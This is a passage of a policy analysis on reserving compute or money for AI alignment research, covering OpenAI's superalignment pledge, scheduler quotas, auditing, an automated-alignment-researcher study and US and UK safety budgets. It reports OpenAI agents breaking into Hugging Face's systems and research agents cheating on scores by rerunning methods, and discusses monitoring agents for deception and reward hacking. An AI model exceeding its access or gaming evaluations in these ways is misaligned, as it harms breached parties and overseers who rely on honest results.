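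Other teams may have used a lot of computing power on superintelligence alignment. If so, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving too little to the team it had created for that work. But neither Kwon in his answer nor Altman in his post identified any other team doing this work or said how much computing power it had used.

### How small a fifth can become

A fixed number of reserved chips becomes a smaller share of a company's computing capacity as the company buys more. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's total capacity multiplies by 2.5 each year. This rate is assumed because the announcement gave neither a starting capacity nor a forecast. If capacity in July 2023 was 100 units, then after *t* years it is 100 × 2.5<sup>*t*</sup>, and a reserve of 20 units is 20% ÷ 2.5<sup>*t*</sup> of the total.

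| Date | Total capacity | 20 units as a share of it | 5 units as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 250 | 8% | 2% |
| July 2025 | 625 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| July 2026 | 1,563 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| July 2027 | 3,906 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The 20-unit column shows the case where alignment researchers keep a fifth of the July 2023 chips throughout. The 5-unit column shows "5% a year for four years", which adds up to a fifth of one year's use of those chips. If OpenAI instead provided 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the fourth, the last installment would be about 1% of its capacity in July 2026.

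Somebody who believed the headlines would have expected 20% of the current total, or about 313 units by July 2026. That is nearly 16 times a reserve of 20 units and more than 60 times a reserve of 5. The exact numbers depend on the growth rate, but the reserve becomes a small part of the company's computing power even if capacity only doubles each year, in which case 20 units are 2.5% of the total after three years. If capacity triples each year, they are 0.7%.

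The same arithmetic helps in judging the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2%. OpenAI's capacity would have been about 215 units when it disbanded the team, ten months after the announcement, so by that figure the team had roughly 2 to 4 units. That would be 10 to 20% of what OpenAI had pledged if the team was entitled to 20 units, and 40 to 80% if it was entitled to 5. If OpenAI had always meant to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, it was on or ahead of schedule.

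OpenAI could have planned to deliver the computing power late, because its research plan called for the most computing power at the end, once an automated researcher existed. But if so, nobody seems to have told the researchers, and Murati's reported remark that the commitment was never realistic doesn't fit such a plan well.

OpenAI's claim to be upholding the pledge is therefore hard to disprove. Under the least demanding reading, which counts every kind of safety work, the company would have needed to use about 0.3% of its computing power for safety in July 2026. A developer that tests its models before releasing them might well use that much without any such pledge.

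### The trial, and the months that remain

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could have made the computing records public. In the spring of 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, heard his claim that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. Safety came up repeatedly, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried to limit its role in the case. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", she told the lawyers, according to the Associated Press's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

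The most relevant testimony came from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she said OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. She also testified that at the end of 2024 the company told her it would dissolve her team and the Superalignment team. She probably misdated the end of the Superalignment team or merged two events, since Kahn reported in May of that year, within days of the disbanding, that the team was gone.

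OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether AI development required massive amounts of computing power. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer gives little support to advocates of reserving computing power for alignment research, though she was talking about OpenAI's overall mission, not what alignment experiments require. The Mendocino Voice's account of her testimony includes no figure for the Superalignment team's share.

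The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, May 19, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026). The case was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict does not settle whether the company kept its pledge on computing power.

The four years end in July 2027, which leaves OpenAI about nine months. At the growth rate assumed above, it could deliver a fifth of one year's use of its July 2023 chips in that time by setting aside about 1% of its capacity, even if it has delivered nothing so far. It is unclear whether OpenAI wants to do so. When the New Yorker's reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing", according to the newsletter Tech Brew. Altman told them the company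 would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Neither the announcement nor the two statements of 2024 commits OpenAI to publishing a final account when the period ends.

### Faults that a public program could repeat

OpenAI pledged a percentage of its computing power without publishing the total. A government could make a more extreme version of this mistake. Suppose the law creating the imaginary $10 billion program reserved 20% of the computing power "secured to date" for alignment research. The program would own no chips on the day the president signed the law, so alignment researchers would be entitled to no computing power.

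The pledge also had an end date but no schedule, so OpenAI's managers could refuse the team's requests in any quarter and still say the company would catch up later. Delay is more dangerous in a program funded by annual appropriations, because the Congress that makes the promise can't be sure a later one will pay for the fourth year.

OpenAI also did not name a recipient with a clear right to the chips. It dedicated them to solving a problem, so when the alignment team complained of a shortage, the company could reply that the promise covered other teams too. If a government program spread over several laboratories made a similar pledge, each director could assume that another laboratory was doing the alignment research.

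Without published accounts, the public had to rely on leaks, and the estimate of 1 to 2% appeared 23 months after the team disbanded. A secret state project would probably leak less than a private company, and its staff could face prison for talking to a reporter.

Finally, nobody outside OpenAI could make it keep the pledge. The senators could ask questions, but OpenAI faced no penalty for answering their letter vaguely. Inside the company, the team had to complain to the same executives who had refused its requests, and when that failed, its members could only accept the refusal or resign. A state-run project would have the same weakness if its director made the final decision on whether the alignment team had received its share.

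## How would a share of money or computing power be counted and delivered?

A reserved share is the money or chip time that goes to alignment research, divided by the total that the program allocates. A law that reserves "20% for safety" defines neither amount, so the program's managers would have to define both, and they could change either one substantially without breaking the law. A fifth of the computing hours can also provide much less than a fifth of the computing power.

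### What counts toward the share

To count as alignment research, an activity has to be about alignment and has to be research. Most disputes would probably be over whether it is research.

Much of the work of training a model to follow instructions is production work rather than alignment research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes applying the company's "core alignment techniques" at more stages of training, for example by training models to be more honest about their actions. The experiments that produced those techniques were alignment research, but applying them to the next model is closer to production work. A program that counted whole production runs could fill its reserve by building a product it had already planned, so a workable rule would count experiments that test a method and exclude the run that applies it.

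Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, also includes work that isn't alignment research. OpenAI's new monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). Working out what the detectors should look for is research, but running them all day is not. Studying a model's internal activity only to make the model run faster is research, but not alignment research.

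For evaluations, the rule could count designing a test for deception and checking that it measures deception. Running the finished test on each new release would be product testing and would not count. Neither designing nor running a test for knowledge of bioweapons would count, because such a test deals with misuse.

Security is mostly outside the definition too, and OpenAI lists it as a separate safeguard from alignment. The program's general defenses against theft should not count. But a sealed environment for studying a model that might try to break out could reasonably count if an alignment team needs it for its own experiments, because it is then part of the cost of those experiments.

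Monitoring AI agents at work matters most for the arithmetic because it can use so much computing power. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced that it had expanded its monitoring of models that use tools in training and testing. When a detector raises a concern, the system passes it to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI estimates that all this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, though the cost varies a lot between workloads. (Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it in training.)

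That 20% is unrelated to the 20% in the company's 2023 pledge. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes monitoring as taking a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is too high. If 60 of a cluster's 100 units of computing power run monitored work, the monitors need another 12 (20% of 60), or 12% of the cluster. Even if the cluster ran only monitored work and its monitors, the monitors' share would be 20 ÷ 120, or one sixth.

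Twelve percent would still use up more than half of a 20% reserve before anyone had run an experiment. Whether it should count depends partly on definitions. Britain's alignment fund pays for work on stopping dangerous actions that a system attempts, so research on better monitors qualifies, such as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduced ways to test how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning. But operating a monitor is a running cost. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the extra computing power, a decision companies normally have to make about operating costs, not research.

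Researchers learn a lot from what monitors catch, so the time they spend analyzing those cases should count toward the reserve. If the monitoring itself also counts, the amount credited to the reserve will rise as the program runs more agents, even if nobody learns anything about why the agents misbehave.

### What the share is a share of

Suppose the imaginary program spends $10 billion a year: $7 billion on hardware, $1.5 billion on research salaries, contracts and grants, $1.1 billion on electricity and operations, and $400 million on security, monitoring and product testing. A one-fifth share would be $2 billion if it were calculated from the whole budget, but $300 million if it were calculated from the research line alone.

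Accountants could produce an intermediate figure by spreading the cost of the hardware over its working life. If chips last five years, the first year's $7 billion purchase adds $1.4 billion to each year's costs, and the program's first-year cost is $4.4 billion instead of $10 billion. If the program makes the same purchase every year, the annual hardware charge reaches $7 billion by the fifth year. A 20% floor would therefore rise from $880 million to $2 billion by the time some AGI projects hoped to be finishing.

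The last column of this table shows what happens if "safety" also includes the $400 million that the program would have spent anyway on security, monitoring and testing.

| What the program takes 20% of | Amount for safety | Guaranteed to alignment research if the $400 million counts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget, $10 billion | $2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| First-year cost with hardware spread over five years, $4.4 billion | $880 million | $480 million |
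| Everything except hardware, $3 billion | $600 million | $200 million |
| Research line only, $1.5 billion | $300 million | Nothing |

In the bottom row, the program meets its obligation before hiring any alignment researchers. It also slightly inflates the share by counting security toward it while leaving security out of the total. A law could prevent this by requiring that anything counted toward the share also be included in the total.

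The largest figure, $2 billion, would be hard to deliver entirely in cash. All but $3 billion of the budget is already going to hardware, so the reserve would take two thirds of the money for staff, power and guards. A sensible director would instead deliver most of it as machine time, perhaps a fifth of the hardware, worth $1.4 billion, and the other $600 million in cash. The value of the reserve would then depend on what the alignment team can do with the machines.

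A share of computing power also depends on which total is used. If half of the program's accelerator-hours go to running finished models for government users (inference), 20% of the hours left for research and training is only 10% of all hours. One reason to leave inference out of the total is that answering an official's questions isn't research, but AI agents that do alignment research also run on inference. A rule that excludes inference from the total but counts those agents toward the share would make the share look bigger than it is.

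### Delivering the hours

The simplest way to deliver a compute share is to give the alignment team its own machines. Other teams can't use them unnoticed, but they sit idle between experiments and limit how large an experiment can be. A team that owns 2,000 of a program's 10,000 chips can never run a test that needs 5,000. If it instead had a fifth of the computing hours on a shared pool of all 10,000, it could run a week-long test of that size about 20 times a year.

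A shared pool needs a scheduler, the software that decides which job runs next and on which chips. The usual way to set a share there is a quota of hours. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California, which runs a supercomputer called Perlmutter for the US Energy Department, compares a project's quota to a bank account in NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*. Each job makes a withdrawal, which NERSC's *QOSes and Charges* calculates as

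hours × nodes × queue factor × machine factor.

A node is one server. Each GPU node on Perlmutter has four accelerators, so one GPU node-hour is four accelerator-hours. The queue factor raises the charge for urgent jobs and lowers it for jobs that can wait, and the machine factor adjusts for differences between computers.

A quota sets how many hours of computing a team gets, but when the team gets them depends on its jobs' priority in the queue. Argonne National Laboratory's *Queue and Scheduling Policy* gives larger jobs higher priority. On Summit, an earlier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the biggest jobs entered the queue as if they had already waited 15 days, according to the lab, while jobs using fewer than 922 of its 4,608 nodes got no such boost. This makes sense for the Energy Department, which pays for these machines partly to run enormous calculations, but an AI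 program with the same rule would favor the main training run over an alignment team's hundreds of small experiments.

A quota can also allow projects to exceed it. Oak Ridge lets projects that have used up their hours keep running at lower priority, so that the machine stays busy (OLCF, *Best Practices 2025*, 2025). On Summit, a project that had exceeded its hours by more than 25% was moved back 365 days in the queue. A similar rule would suit a reserve. The training team could use chips that the alignment team had left idle, and would lose its place when the alignment team came back.

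The opposite arrangement is more dangerous for a reserve. Slurm's *Preemption*, part of the manual for a widely used scheduler, defines preemption as stopping low-priority jobs to let a high-priority job run. How much a stopped job loses depends on the system. At the University of Pittsburgh, Pitt CRC's *Preemptible Partitions* warns users that a preempted job loses its progress and restarts from the beginning. The University of Chicago's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy* gives five minutes' warning, enough to save a copy, and offers a protected tier where jobs cannot be interrupted but are limited to two hours.

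Interruptions can waste a lot of running time. Suppose they come at random, on average once every 24 hours of running time. A job that needs *T* hours without a break, and restarts from zero after each interruption, will take 24 × (e<sup>*T*/24</sup> − 1) hours of running time on average. A 24-hour job therefore takes about 41 hours, and a 48-hour job takes about 153. If the researchers save their progress every three hours, the 24-hour job takes under 26. Saving progress can therefore recover most of the lost time when interruptions are random. In an AI program they probably wouldn't be, because the training team would need extra chips most in the weeks before a release, when the alignment team would want to study the new model.

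Public computing centers charge less for time that can be interrupted. NERSC charges interruptible GPU jobs the full rate for the first two hours, which are guaranteed, and a quarter of it afterward, so a 24-hour job is charged as 7.5 ordinary hours. NCAR, the US atmospheric research center, charges a fifth of its regular rate. Neither center treats an interruptible hour as equal to a regular one, though the discounts are an imperfect measure of the difference in value because centers also use them to fill idle machines.

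The age of the chips matters at least as much. NERSC says its machine factor reflects relative performance and scarcity, and in 2013 it charged 1.5 times as much for time on its Carver machine as on Hopper. An AI program could weight its hours the same way, but it would have to watch for differences that the weights miss. For example, some of Perlmutter's GPU nodes have twice the chip memory of the others, and NERSC charges the same for both, although a large model may fit only on the nodes with more memory.

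These discounts multiply. Suppose 80 of every 100 accelerator-hours in the program run on new chips and 20 run on old chips that do a third as much work per hour. If the alignment team gets all the old chips and none of the new ones, as OpenAI's alignment researchers said roughly happened to them, it has the equivalent of about 6.7 new-chip hours out of the program's 86.7, or about 8 percent.

| How one counts the alignment team's share | Share |
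|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | 20% |
| Adjusted for slow chips | 7.7% |
| Also interruptible, with progress saved every three hours | 7.2% |
| Also interruptible, with day-long jobs restarting from zero | 4.5% |
| Interruptible hours valued at NERSC's price for a day-long job | 2.4% |

A director could report the first row to Congress truthfully.

Good chips are of limited use to alignment researchers without the newest models, because a fault may appear only in the most capable system. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused many of its workloads that involved Astra, then an unreleased model, until it could move them to more secure environments. It sensibly moved safety and alignment work first, which a compute share alone would not have required. The rules for a reserve in a secret state project would need to give researchers an explicit right of access to each new model, including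 its internal workings, by a set deadline after training ends.

### How public supercomputers divide their hours

The Energy Department already divides supercomputer time by percentage. On its two exascale machines for open science, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, the largest share goes to INCITE, a competition open to researchers anywhere in the world. A smaller program, ALCC, serves projects of particular interest to the department, and each facility's managers keep their own reserve. The shares below come from the DOE Office of Science's *Accessing ASCR Facilities*, except the current ALCC range, which comes from its *Call for Proposals*.

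| Program | Frontier and Aurora | Perlmutter |
|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 60% | None listed |
| ALCC | 10 to 30% | 10% (10 to 30% in the current call) |
| Energy Department's own research programs | None listed | 80% |
| Facility managers' reserve | 10% | 10% |

Officials have changed these shares over time. Helland (2009), in *ASCR Facility Allocation Policy*, listed INCITE's share as 80% of the hours at Oak Ridge and Argonne under the outgoing policy. On Summit, the managers' reserve was 20%. Officials can reduce a share in the same way if it exists only as agency policy.

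INCITE also reserves time for researchers within ten years of their doctorates. OLCF (2026) reports that INCITE committed 10% of allocatable time to them for 2026, and that 14 of its 75 projects came through that track. If "allocatable time" means INCITE's own time, the early-career share is about 6% of the machine. The rule is easy to apply because the date of a doctorate is easy to check. Reviewers would have to read the proposals for an alignment research track, but INCITE's peer reviewers already do this. Competition for hours is stiff, with 143 teams requesting more than 141 million node-hours for 2026.

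ALCC takes back hours that projects don't use. On March 1, 2027, a project that has used less than a quarter of its allocation will lose half of the unused balance, according to DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*. A project that had used 200,000 of its 1,000,000 node-hours would lose 400,000. This could hurt an alignment team that was saving its hours for a model due in April, although projects can ask for an exemption. The hours taken back go to other ALCC projects. An alignment reserve could similarly give one alignment team's unused hours to another, instead of to the training run.

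None of these programs is specifically for AI safety. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's list of ways to get computing time includes a program for applying AI to science and the National AI Research Resource pilot, but nothing named for safety or alignment. Alignment researchers can still apply to the general programs.

It is less clear whether the dedicated AI resources reserve a share for safety. California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for public computing in California, puts the US pilot at about 5,000 H100 chips and the UK's AI Research Resource at £300 million. It mentions no safety share for either, but both programs could still give safety projects priority in a particular call for proposals.

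California has not yet decided how to allocate computing power on CalCompute, a proposed public cluster. The state's 2025 AI law, California Legislature's *CA SB53*, provides for a group to design the cluster to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but this part of the law takes effect only if the state appropriates money for it. The group's report is due by January 1, 2027, and the State of California's register, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, shows none on file. The report must recommend a process for choosing users and projects, according to California Compute's *Coalition Research*, so advocates still have a few months to ask for an alignment share. The word "safe" in the law doesn't guarantee them one, because a cluster used for medical research could satisfy it.

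### Are chips now the better thing to reserve?

Reserving money assumes that researchers are the scarce resource and that money can hire them. If AI agents can do much of the research, though, a small team could get results much faster by using more chips than by hiring. The best evidence that agents can do this is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, members of a fellowship program at Anthropic.

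In one experiment, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten alignment failures in small open models, one at a time. The failures included deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and reading one another's results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip.

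The score for each benchmark was the part of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would score one half. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which falls to zero if performance on any one benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues hid another benchmark from the agents and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also barred the agents from copying answers from a stronger model.

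The agents found methods that worked on all ten failures. Anthropic reports that these methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, and that the improvements carried over to the hidden benchmarks and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

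The contest was unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could try about 150 methods per failure and report the best, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw its results. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, which is the kind of problem a second attempt often fixes.

The check on general abilities was also rather weak, because it would reliably catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, and on five failures they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. It is doubtful that a method has aligned a model if it makes the model more honest but worse at following instructions.

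A monitor also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to hide the cheating.

In a separate trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of its behavior. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. A state project would want existing models to help align their successors, and this trial is closer to that. It is a single early result from a company that sells the models, although Anthropic has published the software so that others can repeat the main experiment.

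The costs are most relevant to the choice between money and chips. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one human's eight-hour day. That excludes the chips for training and testing, but those needs were also modest. Training 150 methods for 30 minutes each takes 75 H200-hours.

Taken alone, the study is a poor argument for reserving a fifth of a giant cluster. ALCC alone is offering 1.25 million GPU node-hours on Perlmutter this year, or 5 million accelerator-hours. Although those chips are older than an H200, a tiny part of that time would be enough to repeat the study's training. The argument for a large reserve depends on harder problems. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only when agents work for days, and that researchers will need many long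 runs to see them reliably. If each of 150 tests took three days on 64 chips, they would use about 690,000 accelerator-hours, more than 9,000 times as much as the study's training. Because such failures are hard to observe, Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

People are still necessary. Humans chose the ten failures and inspected examples from each benchmark by hand before the agents could use it. Much alignment research has no benchmark, so reviewers who don't know the right answer could miss an agent's mistakes. A program that reserved only computing power might produce thousands of methods that nobody was competent to judge.

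In a state-run project, chips and model access are probably more important to reserve than money, because an alignment team inside a secure facility can't buy them elsewhere. The team would still need a protected sum for salaries. University researchers can spend a grant on either staff or rented chips, so a fixed split could easily be wrong for them. The project's alignment team should also be able to use the newest models to do research, as well as study them, because otherwise the capabilities team would have better assistants.

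### What an auditor could check

Scheduler records could settle most of the arguments about delivery. They can show which project ran a job, how many nodes it used and for how long, in which queue, and on what kind of chip. From these an auditor could recalculate the share with older chips weighted down, month by month, and compare how long alignment jobs and training jobs waited. The records can also show how often the scheduler stopped an alignment job to make room for something else. (An auditor would want to look at actual use as well as charges, because NERSC bills a project for the nodes it holds even when they sit idle.)

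The auditor would need records for the whole program, because a log of the alignment team's jobs shows only how much computing power that team used, not the program's total. A project that also rented chips from a cloud company could leave those chips out of the total.

Project names in a log show only what people called their work, so someone has to read the code to find out what they did. Public computing centers already claim the right to do this. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, for example, requires users to stay within the scope of their approved project, and it may monitor any activity on its systems and open any file without notice. An auditor with the same access could check a sample. If reviewers examined the jobs behind 400 accelerator-hours drawn at random from the reserve, their estimate of the share that was alignment research would usually be within five percentage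 points of the true share.

The automated-researcher study suggests a way to make such reviews easier. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the results. A separate monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed. A government program could ask its human researchers to write a paragraph under the same rules.

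Some cases would still require judgment. Suppose training a model to stop cheating on programming tasks makes it both more honest and a better product. Two competent reviewers could disagree about which purpose the run served. They might ask the product team whether it would have used its own computing hours for the run, but the team would have a reason to say no, because it would keep those hours if the run counted toward the alignment share.

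## How much do governments spend on AI safety now, and out of what?

The clearest US figure is for CAISI, the testing body at NIST, which could receive at most $10 million in fiscal 2026 and got the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Britain spends about eight times as much on its own institute and also has a grant fund for alignment research. The Trump administration has asked for tens of billions of dollars for AI infrastructure. Safety funding as a share of AI funding ranges from 0.02% to 37%, depending on which figures are compared.

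### CAISI's budget

For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget by about $16 million, to $27 million. According to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing, about $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating American and foreign AI systems for their abilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of the most advanced models, and to "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The request would also add 34 positions to NIST's AI work.

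Most of this is product testing. Some of it could help alignment researchers, for example if CAISI tested whether a model deceives its overseers, but the committee's breakdown has no separate amount for that.

The request is generous compared with the one for NIST overall, whose total funding would fall from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million, although about two thirds of that drop comes from ending one-time projects that members of Congress had asked for.

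CAISI also has problems besides money. Its director lost his job within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The head of NIST is now the center's acting director. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

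By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes the plan to a report in The Information. Critics told the Associated Press that the move could politicize the center's findings, while others thought it might bring more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, leaving the center with a larger budget but less freedom to report unfavorable findings.

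### The bill to put CAISI into law

CAISI exists by executive decision. H.R. 9363, a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish it in law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on June 25, 2026. In February, a bipartisan group of senators had introduced their own bill to put CAISI into law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

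The $20 million, which is only an authorization, is $7 million less than the administration requested for the first of those years.

Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" in committee and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know how much CAISI would need (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher amount, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million. At a hearing on July 22, a day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Obernolte repeated that the center would need "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more resources, partly because the experts it needs can earn far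 more in private companies.

Obernolte would have faced the same difficulty with a percentage. CAISI tests models that other organizations build, so it has no large program of its own to take a percentage of. The committee would first have had to choose one, and the resulting amount would have been very different for NIST's AI work, the Pentagon's data centers and the whole federal research budget.

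The bill would not fund much alignment research either, at least by name. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) directs the center mainly to security and misuse: attempts to steal or tamper with models, and the risk that AI systems help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Interpretability appears in one item on a list of voluntary standards. According to the House Science Committee, members added research on interpretability and explainability at its meeting, along with a duty to track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Interpretability research is the closest thing in the bill to alignment research, but it would share the $20 million with everything else.

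### What Congress has done for fiscal 2027

As of early December 2026, Congress hasn't decided CAISI's budget for the year that began in October. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill for NIST and related agencies in May, by 32 votes to 28 according to Mondaq (2026). The bill would give NIST around $1 billion (Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026)). According to a summary by the committee's Democrats, NIST's main research account, which pays for CAISI, would get $725 million, not counting members' own projects, about 14% less than the comparable 2026 figure.

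The Senate committee released its version on November 12. It gives NIST slightly more, $1.1 billion, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, has no figure for CAISI. The NIST totals don't show what CAISI will receive, since its funding could be specified in the statement accompanying the law, as its $10 million for 2026 was. Either version has room for the full $27 million, though under the House bill NIST would have to find the increase in a shrinking account, presumably at the expense of its other laboratories.

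In the meantime, a continuing resolution, a temporary law that funds agencies when regular appropriations are late, keeps funding largely at 2026 levels through December 11. At $10 million a year, CAISI's share for those 72 days is about $2 million. As of November 30, none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

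Another temporary funding law seems likely. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that the White House has suggested one that could last through March 31, halfway through the fiscal year. If CAISI spends $5 million in that half and Congress then provides the full $27 million for the year, the center would have $22 million for the remaining six months, more than four times its previous rate, and would need to hire most of the new staff in that time. NIST's research money has no expiry date, so CAISI could carry some of it into the next year. A team that had to use its money by September 30 would have more difficulty.

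Democrats take control of both chambers in January and may write the final bills. This probably matters less for CAISI than for most agencies, because members of both parties want to give it more money.

### The money for AI itself

The largest sum is in the administration's defense budget request for fiscal 2027, which includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. The money is in a separate $350 billion package that the administration wants Congress to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve certain spending by a simple majority. Congress had not enacted the package when last reported.

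Few of the people who write spending bills support the plan. The House Appropriations Committee called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion of the package into its regular defense bill, and Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defense subcommittee, warned against relying on "one-time surges of cash" (Senate Appropriations Committee (2026)). MeriTalk lists missile defense, autonomous systems and munitions among the regular bill's priorities but does not mention the AI infrastructure. In mid-November President Trump was still urging senators to use reconciliation for the $350 billion, according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*. His party loses its majorities in January, so it has little time left to pass the money without Democratic votes.

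MeriTalk's article doesn't mention any of the $46 billion being set aside for safety or alignment. This is weak evidence that none is, since a short article about a $1.45 trillion defense request could easily omit it. Bengio and his colleagues proposed a floor of one third for research budgets. The same floor applied to the infrastructure money would be about $15 billion.

Defense research is harder to search because so many projects involve AI. The Senate bill includes $203 billion for research, development and testing of all kinds. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) lists two main AI items in the defense part of the 2026 package. One added $40 million for cooperation with Britain and Australia on technologies that include AI, and the other encouraged laboratories to form educational partnerships. Neither is about alignment, though the Pentagon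 could still be funding alignment research under another name, such as work on making autonomous weapons reliable.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) may matter more to alignment researchers than CAISI. It was the largest federal funder of university computer science in 2024, the latest year with data, and its fiscal 2026 budget is about $8.8 billion. The administration asked for $4.0 billion for 2027. The House bill would provide $7.0 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), and the Senate bill would keep the budget at $8.8 billion.

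The administration's request would therefore add about $17 million to CAISI and take $4.8 billion from NSF. If NSF's cuts were spread evenly, total federal funding for AI safety would fall as long as safety researchers now get more than about 0.35% of NSF's money. The cuts might be uneven, since the administration favors AI over most other fields. Still, advocates who look only at CAISI's budget could miss an overall drop in funding for safety research.

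AI developers have reportedly committed $2.4 billion in computing power to the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. One percent of that would be worth $24 million, more than twice CAISI's yearly budget. In July 2026 the government also pledged $5 billion to boost AI in publicly backed science (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Both efforts aim to use AI for science, and some alignment research would fit there because a laboratory that depends on AI-written results has good reason to care whether the AI is honest. This is an argument for a reserve, but it doesn't show that one exists.

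President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force doesn't seem to add research funding. When the Associated Press asked about CAISI in November, the White House replied that Trump had formally established the Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers, but, as reported, it didn't mention money for research.

### Britain's institute and its alignment fund

The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about one eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies that the British budget is roughly $80 million. That budget covers all of the institute's work, including testing and security.

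The Alignment Project is the only fund described here that a government created specifically for alignment research. It totals over £27 million, or about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution of $7.5 million (£5.6 million). According to Business Today, OpenAI says its money has no influence on which projects the institute selects.

Only part of the £27 million is public spending. OpenAI gave about a fifth of it, so the British government and all other contributors together gave at most £21.4 million, or about $29 million. Congress gave CAISI about the same amount over three years, but CAISI's money is mostly for testing, while the British money is all for alignment research.

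The fund is also a single sum rather than an annual budget. If the institute paid it out over two years, it would spend about £13.5 million a year, and spending after that would depend on whether anyone added money.

### Comparing the amounts

The table compares AI safety funding with several larger sums. It covers only two countries. Other governments, including those of Canada and Japan, also fund AI safety work, so the amounts are not a world total.

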